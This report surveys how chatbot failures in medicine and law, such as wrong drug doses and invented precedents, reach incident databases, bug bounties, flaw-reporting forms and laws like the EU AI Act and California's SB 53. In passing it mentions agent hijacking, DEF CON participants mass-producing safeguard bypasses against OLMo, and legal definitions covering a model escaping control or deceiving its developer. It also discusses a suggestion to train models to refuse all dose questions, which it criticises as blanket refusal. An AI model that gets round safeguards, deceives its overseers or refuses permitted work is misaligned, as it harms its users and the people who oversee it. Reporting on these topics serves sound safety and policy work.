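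Their sources include medical organisations as well as newspapers. In November, the sources on the home page included a notice to patients from Weill Cornell Medicine about the unauthorised use of health data in AI tools, and a warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia about a doctored video of a surgeon. A professional body can therefore get a case into the database, although neither of these cases concerned a wrong medical answer.

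The OECD's monitor has about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the monitor includes hazards as well as incidents. In October 2026 it listed about 18,100 of the two combined, drawn from news articles supplied by the company Event Registry. Software does much of the work that human editors do at the AI Incident Database, and the OECD marks the explanations for each label as AI-generated. For example, the software labelled an article about how AI could be misused for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Because the monitor depends on news, a doctor's case report is unlikely to enter it unless a journalist writes about it.

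A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), works more like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases, mostly from the press, and editors review them. AIAAIC also covers controversies, so a public dispute about a system may be enough for an entry. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which compares how medical AI and drugs are monitored, points out that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database is designed for healthcare.

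### Which specialist findings get in?

A journal article about a patient who came to harm can become an entry in an incident database. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with symptoms including psychosis, and spent three weeks in hospital. The case became Incident 1166 in the AI Incident Database, whose editors attached an abridged version of the article. The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so neither the article nor the entry contains the prompt that led to the poisoning.

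Most of the medical literature on chatbots doesn't describe a harmed patient. Under the rules used by the AI Incident Database's editors, wrong answers in a test don't count as incidents if nobody acted on them. A paper that demonstrates a weakness or reports a pattern without identifiable events is normally an "issue", the database's term for a hazard. The 888 chatbot answers that Draelos and colleagues collected would therefore be an issue at most. The preference for real events dates from the start of the project, when, by the database's own account, the collection left out results that were hypothetical, academic or had caused no real harm.

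The editors' classification of the pharmacist's case would depend on how far the wrong dose got. If she noticed the 400 milligrams on her screen and corrected it, they would probably call it a product error. If she entered the dose and a nurse stopped it at the bedside, it could count as a near miss, because someone outside the AI system prevented the harm. The editors would still need a public source, so a hospital's internal safety report would not be enough.

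Invented legal citations qualify as incidents more easily, because they count once a lawyer files them in court, and the filing is usually public. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, Atherton put 19 in a group for failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records. He had no medical group. He listed robotaxis and delivery robots alongside an allegation that an AI navigation system had contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation.

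Even the legal coverage is thin. By late 2025, Damien Charlotin was adding several court decisions a day to his own database, which would add up to hundreds in three months. An engineer studying invented citations would do better to start with his database.

The editors accept only real events, which keeps the work manageable for two people and makes serious cases easier to find. But the rule excludes much of the evidence that a developer could test, such as the prompts in the study by Draelos and colleagues, which involved no victim. Someone was harmed in the bromide case, but there is no prompt for a developer to test.

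*From model failure to system harm*, a proposal for safer medical AI, would require reports to include the version, input and output, what the user did next, how serious the outcome was and, where possible, how often people used the product. Newspapers rarely print these details, so an incident database built on press reports can't supply them.

### What editors can't settle

Paeth and colleagues, who work on the AI Incident Database, describe four recurring problems that make some events hard to record in a database even with good sources.

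Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families, and some of their children went into foster care. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. A database editor also has to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or thousands.

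The second problem is repetition, which matters most for chatbots because a model with millions of users can give many of them the same wrong answer. The database calls such repeats *variants* if they involve the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. If ten hospitals reported the same doubled dose, a developer could see that the error wasn't a one-off. But the editors could group the ten cases as variants only if they knew the hospitals had used the same system.

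In other cases, the harm is spread so widely that nobody can identify a particular victim. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors record such cases but find them hard to compare with incidents like a car crash.

Finally, facts may be missing. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between information that exists but isn't public, such as a company's logs, and information that nobody can recover because the logs were incomplete or have been destroyed. A legal duty to report could help with the first kind but not the second. It also couldn't always establish cause, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

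### Do companies respond?

The database's founders hoped companies would add technical details themselves. In 2023 the editors began tagging official responses, which are public statements where a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident and, ideally, explains what it will change.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, spread over 48 incidents. The researchers read these and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents or politicians, or comments that journalists had obtained from the company. (One passage gives the total as 64, but the paper's finding that 97% did not meet the definition fits 163.)

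The five responses included a blog post by Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a statement by Google about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. In each case the company said it would learn from the incident but did not say what it had learned. No company appeared to have sent its response to the database directly.

A sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised. In an indirect response, a spokesperson for the maker said customers could adapt the model to their own practice, which moved some of the responsibility to the hospitals.

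Companies didn't respond more often when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the deployer, mostly deepfakes, were about three times as common among those with responses as in the whole database. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians proposed new laws, but none of these responses came from the developers of the technology.

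Richards and colleagues found that responses were more substantive when a regulator had authority over the harm. They looked at seven incidents that drew a response and in which a large technology company had harmed its users with a system it both built and deployed. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the companies mostly did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily turn off a feature. The victim's status may matter too. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation.

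These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, so they are better treated as hypotheses. They also concern public statements, and a company may fix a fault without announcing it. The researchers found no responses from large developers in cases where another business had deployed their language model. This finding is the most relevant to hospitals and law firms, since a hospital that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is in the same position as those businesses.

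### Can past incidents improve new products?

Many specialists use AI through products that other companies have built on existing models. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers of such products and surveyed another 86 for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They also classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the concerns the interviewees had raised. An incident could fall into several classes.

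Unreliable models featured in 50.3% of the incidents, and harmful, biased or inappropriate output in 32.4%. Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on the software's answers, featured in 30.9%. An example would be a doctor copying an unchecked AI summary into a patient's record. Survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important of eight concerns, although it still averaged 4.21 out of 5.

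The respondents also asked users about safety problems less often than they did any other practice in the survey. The average frequency was 2.86 on a scale of 1 to 4, and 12.8% of respondents never asked. So a pharmacist who wanted to report a wrong dose to the maker of her hospital's software might find that the company wasn't collecting such reports.

The mismatch between concerns and incidents also has a less worrying explanation, which is that the database relies on press reports. Nearly all respondents rated the content of training data as very important, yet few incidents involved it. Journalists can see that a chatbot gave a wrong answer but usually can't see which training data caused it, so a press-based database will understate problems with data. Gao and colleagues made the comparison themselves and don't report that the developers used the database.

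The AI Incident Database lists product developers and system architects among its current users, who can search it for past failures. Its Risk Checklists feature, which Paeth and colleagues describe, lets a developer look up incidents by a system's goal, method or possible failure. These tools help only people who already think to search for past incidents.

Another tool, *Farsight* (2024), by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, shows developers news stories about related incidents while they write a prompt for a new AI application. In a study of 42 people who prototype such applications, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using the tool. Farsight also suggested harms generated by a language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the incidents alone. The study didn't measure whether participants later built safer products. Richards and colleagues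 cite similar evidence from a university course on machine learning, in which working with the AI Incident Database improved students' understanding of AI harms and their sense of urgency.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, August 2026), the database's most recent work on this problem, describes a method developed by Trustible, a company that helps others manage AI risks and sponsors the database. Searching by a model's name returns many unrelated incidents if the model is popular, and misses the same kind of failure in other models. Trustible therefore compares what the systems were for.

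Suppose a hospital plans a chatbot to answer nurses' questions about children's medicines. A language model summarizes the plan as a short statement of purpose. For each past incident, it also writes the statement of purpose that someone might have written before the system involved went into use. The software converts all the statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the incidents whose statements are closest to the hospital's. The hospital might then see a dosing error by another company's chatbot, even if the two descriptions had few words in common.

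The method can only find incidents in the database, which contains few ordinary medical errors. The language model may also misstate what a system was for. Kornilova and colleagues report no test of whether the matches are accurate or change what anyone builds. Even if the method works well, the warning goes to the hospital or company that plans to use a model. It could prevent a repeat there, for instance by prompting the hospital to add a dose check, but the model's developer would learn nothing from it.

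### Do lawsuits discourage companies from keeping records?

Developers know more about their models' failures than any journalist, but they rarely share this knowledge. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the fear of lawsuits. To win damages, a person usually has to show that a product caused harm, and an incident record describes that harm. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A careful internal report written to help engineers understand why a chatbot recommended a double dose for a child would also help the family's lawyer.

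McGregor thinks the legal danger to companies is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims. Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm.

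He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the example of the double dose, the lawyers might tell the engineers to test every answer that involves a daily total, without telling them about the child who was harmed. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already have systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and the subject is less contentious. They could add other harms later. In the long run he wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they expect others to learn from them.

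These proposals are realistic, but they wouldn't do much for specialists at first, because a wrong antibiotic dose isn't a security incident. If the lessons stay inside one company, its competitors can make the same mistake, which is what McGregor founded the database to prevent. The legal protection is also limited. Under American law, a company can usually keep confidential what its staff tell its lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a court could still order it to hand over the conversation containing the wrong dose.

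There is also a long-standing argument that liability makes products safer, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. An invented example helps show how both arguments can be right. A fault caused $10 million of harm last year and will cause the same next year unless the company spends $2 million on a repair. With no written record, victims have a 10% chance of winning damages. If the company doesn't make the repair, it can expect to pay $1 million for each year's harm, or $2 million in total.

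If the company writes an honest record that victims can obtain, their chance of winning rises to 50%. Recording and repairing the fault would then cost $7 million, made up of $5 million for last year's harm and $2 million for the repair. The company saves money by not looking into the problem, as McGregor fears.

Keeping the record out of court wouldn't change this. The company would pay $3 million if it made the repair ($1 million for last year and $2 million for the repair itself), which is still more than the $2 million cost of doing nothing. But if the law required the company to keep a record that victims could use, it would pay $7 million with the repair and $10 million without it, so it would make the repair. The example leaves out reputation and any harm after next year, both of which would strengthen the case for repair. It suggests that liability works best when companies can't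 avoid keeping records.

The aviation industry learns from accidents while remaining liable for them. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but airlines still have to compensate victims. American courts also generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective. An AI developer that fixes a fault therefore already has some protection, but it has less for the document in which its engineers explain what went wrong.

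McGregor's explanation is plausible and comes from eight years of trying to get companies to share, but he doesn't test it against other explanations. Companies might also stay silent to protect their reputation or trade secrets, or because reporting takes work and brings them nothing. If these reasons matter more, legal protection alone wouldn't persuade them to report.

### What the law requires

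The EU's AI Act makes some reports of *serious incidents* mandatory. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Two of the Act's reporting duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that help judges research and apply the law. General chatbots and lawyers' research tools usually aren't classed as high-risk.

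| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Threshold | Start date | Would an ordinary medical or legal error count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, to the provider and the national authority | A serious incident, or reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or rights | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission proposed a delay | Possibly, if it points to a continuing risk |
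| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority | A serious incident, normally within 15 days, or 10 for a death | As for Article 26 | No, unless the harm is serious |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 | No, unless the harm is serious |
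| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | No |
| H.R. 9333 (US bill) | Voluntary at first | Still to be settled | Introduced in June 2026 | Unclear |

Article 26 would help the pharmacist most. Suppose her hospital uses a high-risk dosing tool as instructed and finds that it repeatedly doubles children's doses. Even if staff catch every error, the hospital may have reason to think that the tool poses a risk. It would then have to stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider first, and immediately. But as with American device reports, the report may reach the start-up that built the tool and not the company whose model the tool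 runs on.

Article 73 adds little for AI medical devices because their makers already have to report injuries under European device law, so it requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A precedent invented by a judge's research tool might count as such a breach if it affected someone's right to a fair trial, but not if the judge noticed it in time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which both articles depend on. The rules would then apply from December 2027 at the latest for AI used in areas such as courts and hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone planning around the original 2026 date should check whether the delay has become law.

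Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. If a chatbot's dosing advice seriously harmed a child, the developer might have to report it, but only if the developer found out. A hospital that uses a general chatbot usually has no duty under Article 26 to tell the developer.

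California set its threshold far higher. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Examples are a model helping someone make biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. The only other critical safety incidents are injuries or deaths from stolen or altered models or from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition doesn't include errors such as a wrong dose or an invented legal precedent, even when they happen often.

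Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office, so a doctor who came across one could report it there. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office is due to publish an anonymised summary each year, but it is unlikely to contain enough detail for one developer to learn from another's mistake.

H.R. 9333 could cover more ordinary failures. McGregor, writing a week after its introduction, says it aims to define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and adverse events, and to create a path to federal reporting. He expects a difficult political argument over the thresholds. If the final version is limited to security or catastrophes, it will leave out the pharmacist's report, as SB 53 does.

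The European rules may also give developers a reason to read the incident databases. The voluntary code of practice for Article 55, published in July 2025, commits signatories to look for serious incidents in outside sources, including press reports, research papers and incident databases. A developer that follows the code should come across a case such as the bromide poisoning, but it has no similar duty to look for a study in which doctors found dozens of unsafe answers before anyone was hurt.

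## Can a doctor or lawyer report a failure through a developer's form or bug bounty?

A specialist can report a failure directly to a large developer instead of waiting for the developer to find it in a newspaper or database. Some developers also pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties, which cover only faults within a stated scope. The developers designed most of these channels for security researchers, so a pharmacist reporting a wrong dose or a lawyer reporting an invented precedent may find that no bug bounty covers the failure.

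### Finding the right form

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI ran two, Anthropic and Google ran one each, and security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations ran the rest. The team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. These included AI companies, universities and bug bounty platforms, but no hospitals, law firms or professional bodies for doctors or lawyers.

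Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or couldn't tell which one suited a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports. A doctor would presumably find it even harder to choose the right one.

Three of the four developer forms accepted only vulnerability reports. The fourth, OpenAI's Report Content form, is meant for ordinary users and covers safety incidents. The systems with the broadest scope were mostly databases, whose operators can't change a model.

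Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: those of Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with software vulnerabilities. Anonymity could matter to a nurse who fears her employer's reaction.

The forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which catalogs attacks on AI systems. Most had no dedicated field for the model's version.

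Eight of the 12 organisations coordinated with others after receiving a report, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers told competitors about flaws their models might share. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The team looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sent people to its public bug bounty instead.

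### How a bounty sorts and pays

A bug bounty starts with a published policy on what is in scope. When a report arrives, a reviewer checks it against the policy and tries to reproduce the problem. Anthropic pays nothing if the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce it. The reviewer then looks for earlier reports of the same fault, because Anthropic pays only for the first one it can reproduce. It also pays a single reward for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause.

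Payment depends on severity. One panel at Google reviews reports of both security problems and abuse, and pays the highest amount a report qualifies for under either category, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested fixes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

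This procedure suits conventional security bugs. If a stranger can open someone else's conversations, a reviewer can confirm the flaw and an engineer can fix it. OpenAI left the content of answers out of its first bounty in 2023 for a similar reason. TechTarget reported that the company thought model safety issues were a poor fit because they weren't "individual, discrete bugs".

### Would a wrong dose or an invented precedent qualify?

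Anthropic's policy of May 2026 excludes both cases from its bug bounty, which doesn't cover hallucinations or other problems in what the model writes. The policy gives a separate email address for safety issues. The pharmacist could report the 400-milligram dose there, with enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce it. The lawyer could try too, though an invented precedent is less obviously a safety issue. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three working days, but the policy has no such promise for the safety address. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company's other bounties include one for weaknesses in its classifiers, but that bounty wouldn't cover either case.

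*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's current AI bounty in October 2025. The bounty excludes problems with content because Google doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the exclusions. Google asks people to report such problems from inside the product. Under earlier criteria, Google (2023) also refused rewards for issues it already knew about, which might have ruled out reports of invented legal precedents, since these are among the best-known failures of chatbots.

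OpenAI leaves the most room for reports from doctors and lawyers. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new program lists problems such as attackers hijacking an AI agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf), leaks of the company's own information, and ways around account bans. It doesn't list wrong drug doses or invented legal precedents, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

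The pharmacist can reasonably argue that the wrong answer could cause harm, since a parent could follow the advice. But a single wrong answer doesn't point to a specific fix. If she can show that the chatbot confuses daily totals with single doses, she would have a better case, because she could propose a check for that error. The lawyer has a weaker case because models invent precedents on all sorts of subjects, and no single fix would stop that. If OpenAI rejected either report, the pharmacist or lawyer could still use its Report Content form.

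| Developer | Would a bounty cover these errors? | Where else to send them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not by default; possibly case by case | The Report Content form |
| Anthropic | No | The separate email address for safety issues |
| Google | No | The reporting function inside the product |

These errors wouldn't enter the public list of numbered software vulnerabilities either. OpenAI can issue numbers for flaws in its own products, but doesn't issue them for hallucinations.

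None of the three developers lists biased answers as grounds for a reward. But bounties can cover problems other than security. Longpre and colleagues cite one that Twitter ran for bias in its photo-cropping algorithm and one that the group Queer in AI held for bias against queer people. A developer could run a similar event for errors in paediatric doses, with pharmacists as participants and judges.

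### Two days of judging reports at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that did accept reports of wrong answers, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance, and deliberately overstated OLMo's abilities in it. Over two days, 495 participants looked for behaviour that contradicted the card. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

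The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They asked whether each problem was important, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. To save time, they made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They returned most reports to the participants at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure and no systematic flaw.

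One security engineer objected when the judges rejected his single examples, so they began offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. At the end of the first day, they stopped paying $50 for examples that got past OLMo's safeguards, because participants could mass-produce them. This annoyed the engineer again, but after several conversations with the judges he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have persisted without the small early rewards.

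A policy researcher's report was closer to one a lawyer might send. The model card implied that OLMo was suitable for legal advice, and the researcher showed that it readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges rewrote the card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues believe that the change makes cases like *Mata v. Avianca* much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a precedent exists probably won't read a model card, and the new wording didn't change OLMo's answers.

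The judges had legal experts on hand for such reports. They expect a developer whose users include doctors to need medical experts as well. If a developer can't judge reports about a use, they suggest it consider prohibiting that use and training the model to decline. The pharmacist's report could then lead to a chatbot that refuses all questions about doses, including the many it would have answered correctly.

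### From one bad answer to an error rate

The DEF CON judges objected to single examples on statistical grounds. Suppose a developer already knows that its chatbot gets 2% of children's doses wrong, and a pharmacist asks it 100 questions about them. (Both figures are invented.) The pharmacist has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. The developer therefore learns nothing new from a report of one wrong dose, especially if the pharmacist doesn't say how many right answers they also saw.

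She can find out more in half an hour. She writes ten questions about different drugs and weights, puts each one to the chatbot once in a new conversation, and records every answer. She doesn't count the original error, because it was her reason for running the test. If three of the ten answers are wrong, she has good evidence of a larger problem, since a chatbot with a 2% error rate would get three or more wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. But ten questions give only a rough estimate of the true error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 60%.

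With 100 questions and 12 errors, the interval narrows to between 7% and 20%. A larger test can also suggest a cause. Suppose half of the questions are about drugs whose guideline gives a daily total, and half are about drugs whose guideline gives the single dose. If 11 of the 12 errors involve daily totals, the error rates are 22% and 2%. If the two kinds of question were equally hard for the chatbot, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. The engineer can then check whether the chatbot confuses daily totals with single doses, and use the 100 questions to test a fix.

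A lawyer could ask a chatbot 100 research questions and look up every case it cites. She should count the answers that contain an invented case, not the total number of invented cases, because one answer may contain five.

The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the failures. They also couldn't label each answer as, for example, safe or unsafe, though such labels would be a doctor's main contribution. McGregor and colleagues consider labeling the most valuable feature to add.

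Some kinds of flaw deserve attention at lower error rates than others. OpenAI accepts a report about a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. If it applied the same threshold to dosing errors, it would reject a report that a model gets doses wrong 22% of the time, a rate no pharmacist would tolerate in a colleague.

### Standard reports and protection for testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report that any developer could use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) summarises what it would contain: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it and the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce the bad answers. A pharmacist who had done the 100-question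 test could fill in every part.

Under the proposal, developers would also protect people who test their models in good faith. A developer's terms of service may forbid automatic data collection, so a hospital team that used a script to ask its questions could break them. Testers also risk account bans, according to Stanford HAI. Under a "safe harbour", the developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the tester had broken its published rules for research.

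Anthropic already makes such a promise in its bug bounty policy, but the promise covers people looking for vulnerabilities under that policy. The policy excludes hallucinations, so a doctor who tests medical answers can't be sure the promise covers her. Anthropic also asks researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until it confirms in writing that they may disclose it. Secrecy makes sense when publication would help an attacker before the company has fixed the problem. But a wrong dose can do harm without an attacker, and early publication could warn parents and other hospitals. Developers that widen their programmes to cover such errors should not simply copy the secrecy rules.

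Longpre and Appel also want a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone able to act on it. Recipients could include the model's developer, companies that build products on the model and government agencies. The public would learn of the report after a delay. If a hospital reported a wrong dose from a start-up's symptom checker, the centre could tell both the start-up and the company that trained the model.

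### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI puts part of this proposal into practice. Zhu and colleagues released a demonstration version with an eight-step form on 1 July 2026. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the ordinary report and brings up guidance on contacting the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The pharmacist, who corrected the dose before anyone took it, would answer "no" to all three, so the form would treat her case as a hazard and skip the questions about attackers.

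In the second step she identifies the AI system, or marks it as unknown, and can leave her contact details. The next steps cover the type of harm, a description, the evidence, and how serious and common the problem is. The form also links to the relevant product's policies so that she can check whether the answer breaks one. In the eighth step she downloads the report and chooses who should receive it, starting from a list the software selected. Only six fields are required, but she can fill in up to 30.

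Someone reporting a failure can download the report without the site keeping a copy, and the design includes an automatic scan of free text for personal information. Both features should help doctors and lawyers, who have to keep what patients and clients tell them confidential. They would still need to remove identifying details themselves, since a scan can miss an unusual diagnosis that identifies a patient.

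At launch, the demonstration sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. If the pharmacist chose others in the last step, she would get a list of recipients and a file to send to them herself. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, also from July, describes a working link to the CERT Coordination Center's reporting platform. Staff there review each report and can arrange for the affected companies to hear about it. The FLARE-AI team doesn't appear to have announced full delivery since then, so for now the pharmacist should also send the file to the developer.

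The CERT Coordination Center is better suited to handling a security flaw than a wrong drug dose. Its staff can assign a vulnerability number and publish a notice to software companies, but they aren't pharmacists. FLARE-AI can also prepare reports for incident databases, where cases in which someone was harmed are preferred.

Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. In their trials, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. A trial with hospital staff would be a harder test because they have less time and may not know which model they are using.

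### Why recipients hesitate to open the door

A form open to everyone can attract more reports than anyone can read. In October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The company had complained since March about reports of trivial or non-existent bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The paused programme is separate from Google's AI bounty, but a form for reporting wrong answers would be at least as exposed, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write a plausible complaint about another chatbot.

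Even honest reports take time to assess. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in 100,000 sends a report each week. At half an hour each, those 5,000 reports would take 2,500 hours, or the full working week of more than 60 people. For medical reports, some of those people would have to be doctors.

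Bug bounty platforms reduce the work of reviewing reports by favouring people whose earlier reports were good, and McGregor and colleagues recommend this for AI flaws too. But a doctor with one important report would then wait behind a hacker who had sent 50 minor ones. A developer could instead give priority to reporters who prove that they hold a professional licence, or to reports that include the model's error rate and its full set of answers.

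Duplicates are another burden. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports that differ only slightly in their prompts or answers could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of by exact match. Grouping duplicates is better than deleting them, because repeated reports of a wrong dose help show that the error isn't a one-off. Anthropic pays only for the first report, which is sensible for security bugs, where a second report usually adds little, but would discourage people from supplying this evidence.

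Recipients and reporters may also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Security teams usually ask whether a fault exposes or alters private data or makes a system unavailable. An answer that gives the wrong dose does none of these, so its severity score could be close to zero even if it endangers a child's life. At DEF CON, the judges found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's intentions or on a country's laws and customs.

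Some flaws look minor in one conversation but serious across millions. Academics gave Longpre and colleagues the examples of flattery and subtle misinformation, and the team changed the form to ask separately about harm to individuals and to society. People filing reports can now describe both, but they usually can't know how many others received the same answer. The developer can search its records for that number, though it may need a specialist such as a pharmacist to recognise which answers are wrong.

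## How do user ratings and hired specialists feed into training?

Developers collect user ratings, read samples of conversations and pay specialists to judge answers, and all of this can affect training. A pharmacist who has no time for a report form can still click the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, but the click doesn't explain what was wrong. A pharmacist hired by the developer could explain it, but only if the developer has asked about drug doses.

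### From a click to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's post-training. Engineers first train the model on ideal answers from people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much weight each signal gets affects how the finished model behaves.

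Suppose the pharmacist clicks thumbs-down on the answer that gives 400 milligrams instead of 200. OpenAI has used such clicks as a reward signal. Its account doesn't explain how, but developers commonly use ratings to train a reward model. The pharmacist's click would then be one of a great many ratings, and it wouldn't show that the dose was the problem.

A person may also read the conversation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who knew the guideline could write "200 milligrams twice a day", and engineers could train the model on that answer. In the notice, Google describes the reviewers as trained but doesn't promise that anyone with medical training will read the medical chats. A developer can also keep a conversation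 as a test, as Anthropic did with troubled conversations users sent through its feedback button.

The pharmacist could complain to customer support instead. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on. But a thumbs-down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. So if the pharmacist has opted out, carefully explaining the error to support gives OpenAI less to train on than a thumbs-down would, although support staff could still pass her message to an engineer.

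### Conversations that stay out of training

The rules depend on the product and the type of account.

| Product | Can the developer train on ordinary conversations? | What does a rating change? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | The developer may use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT for businesses and healthcare organisations | Not by default; the organisation can opt in | Depends on what the organisation has agreed to share |
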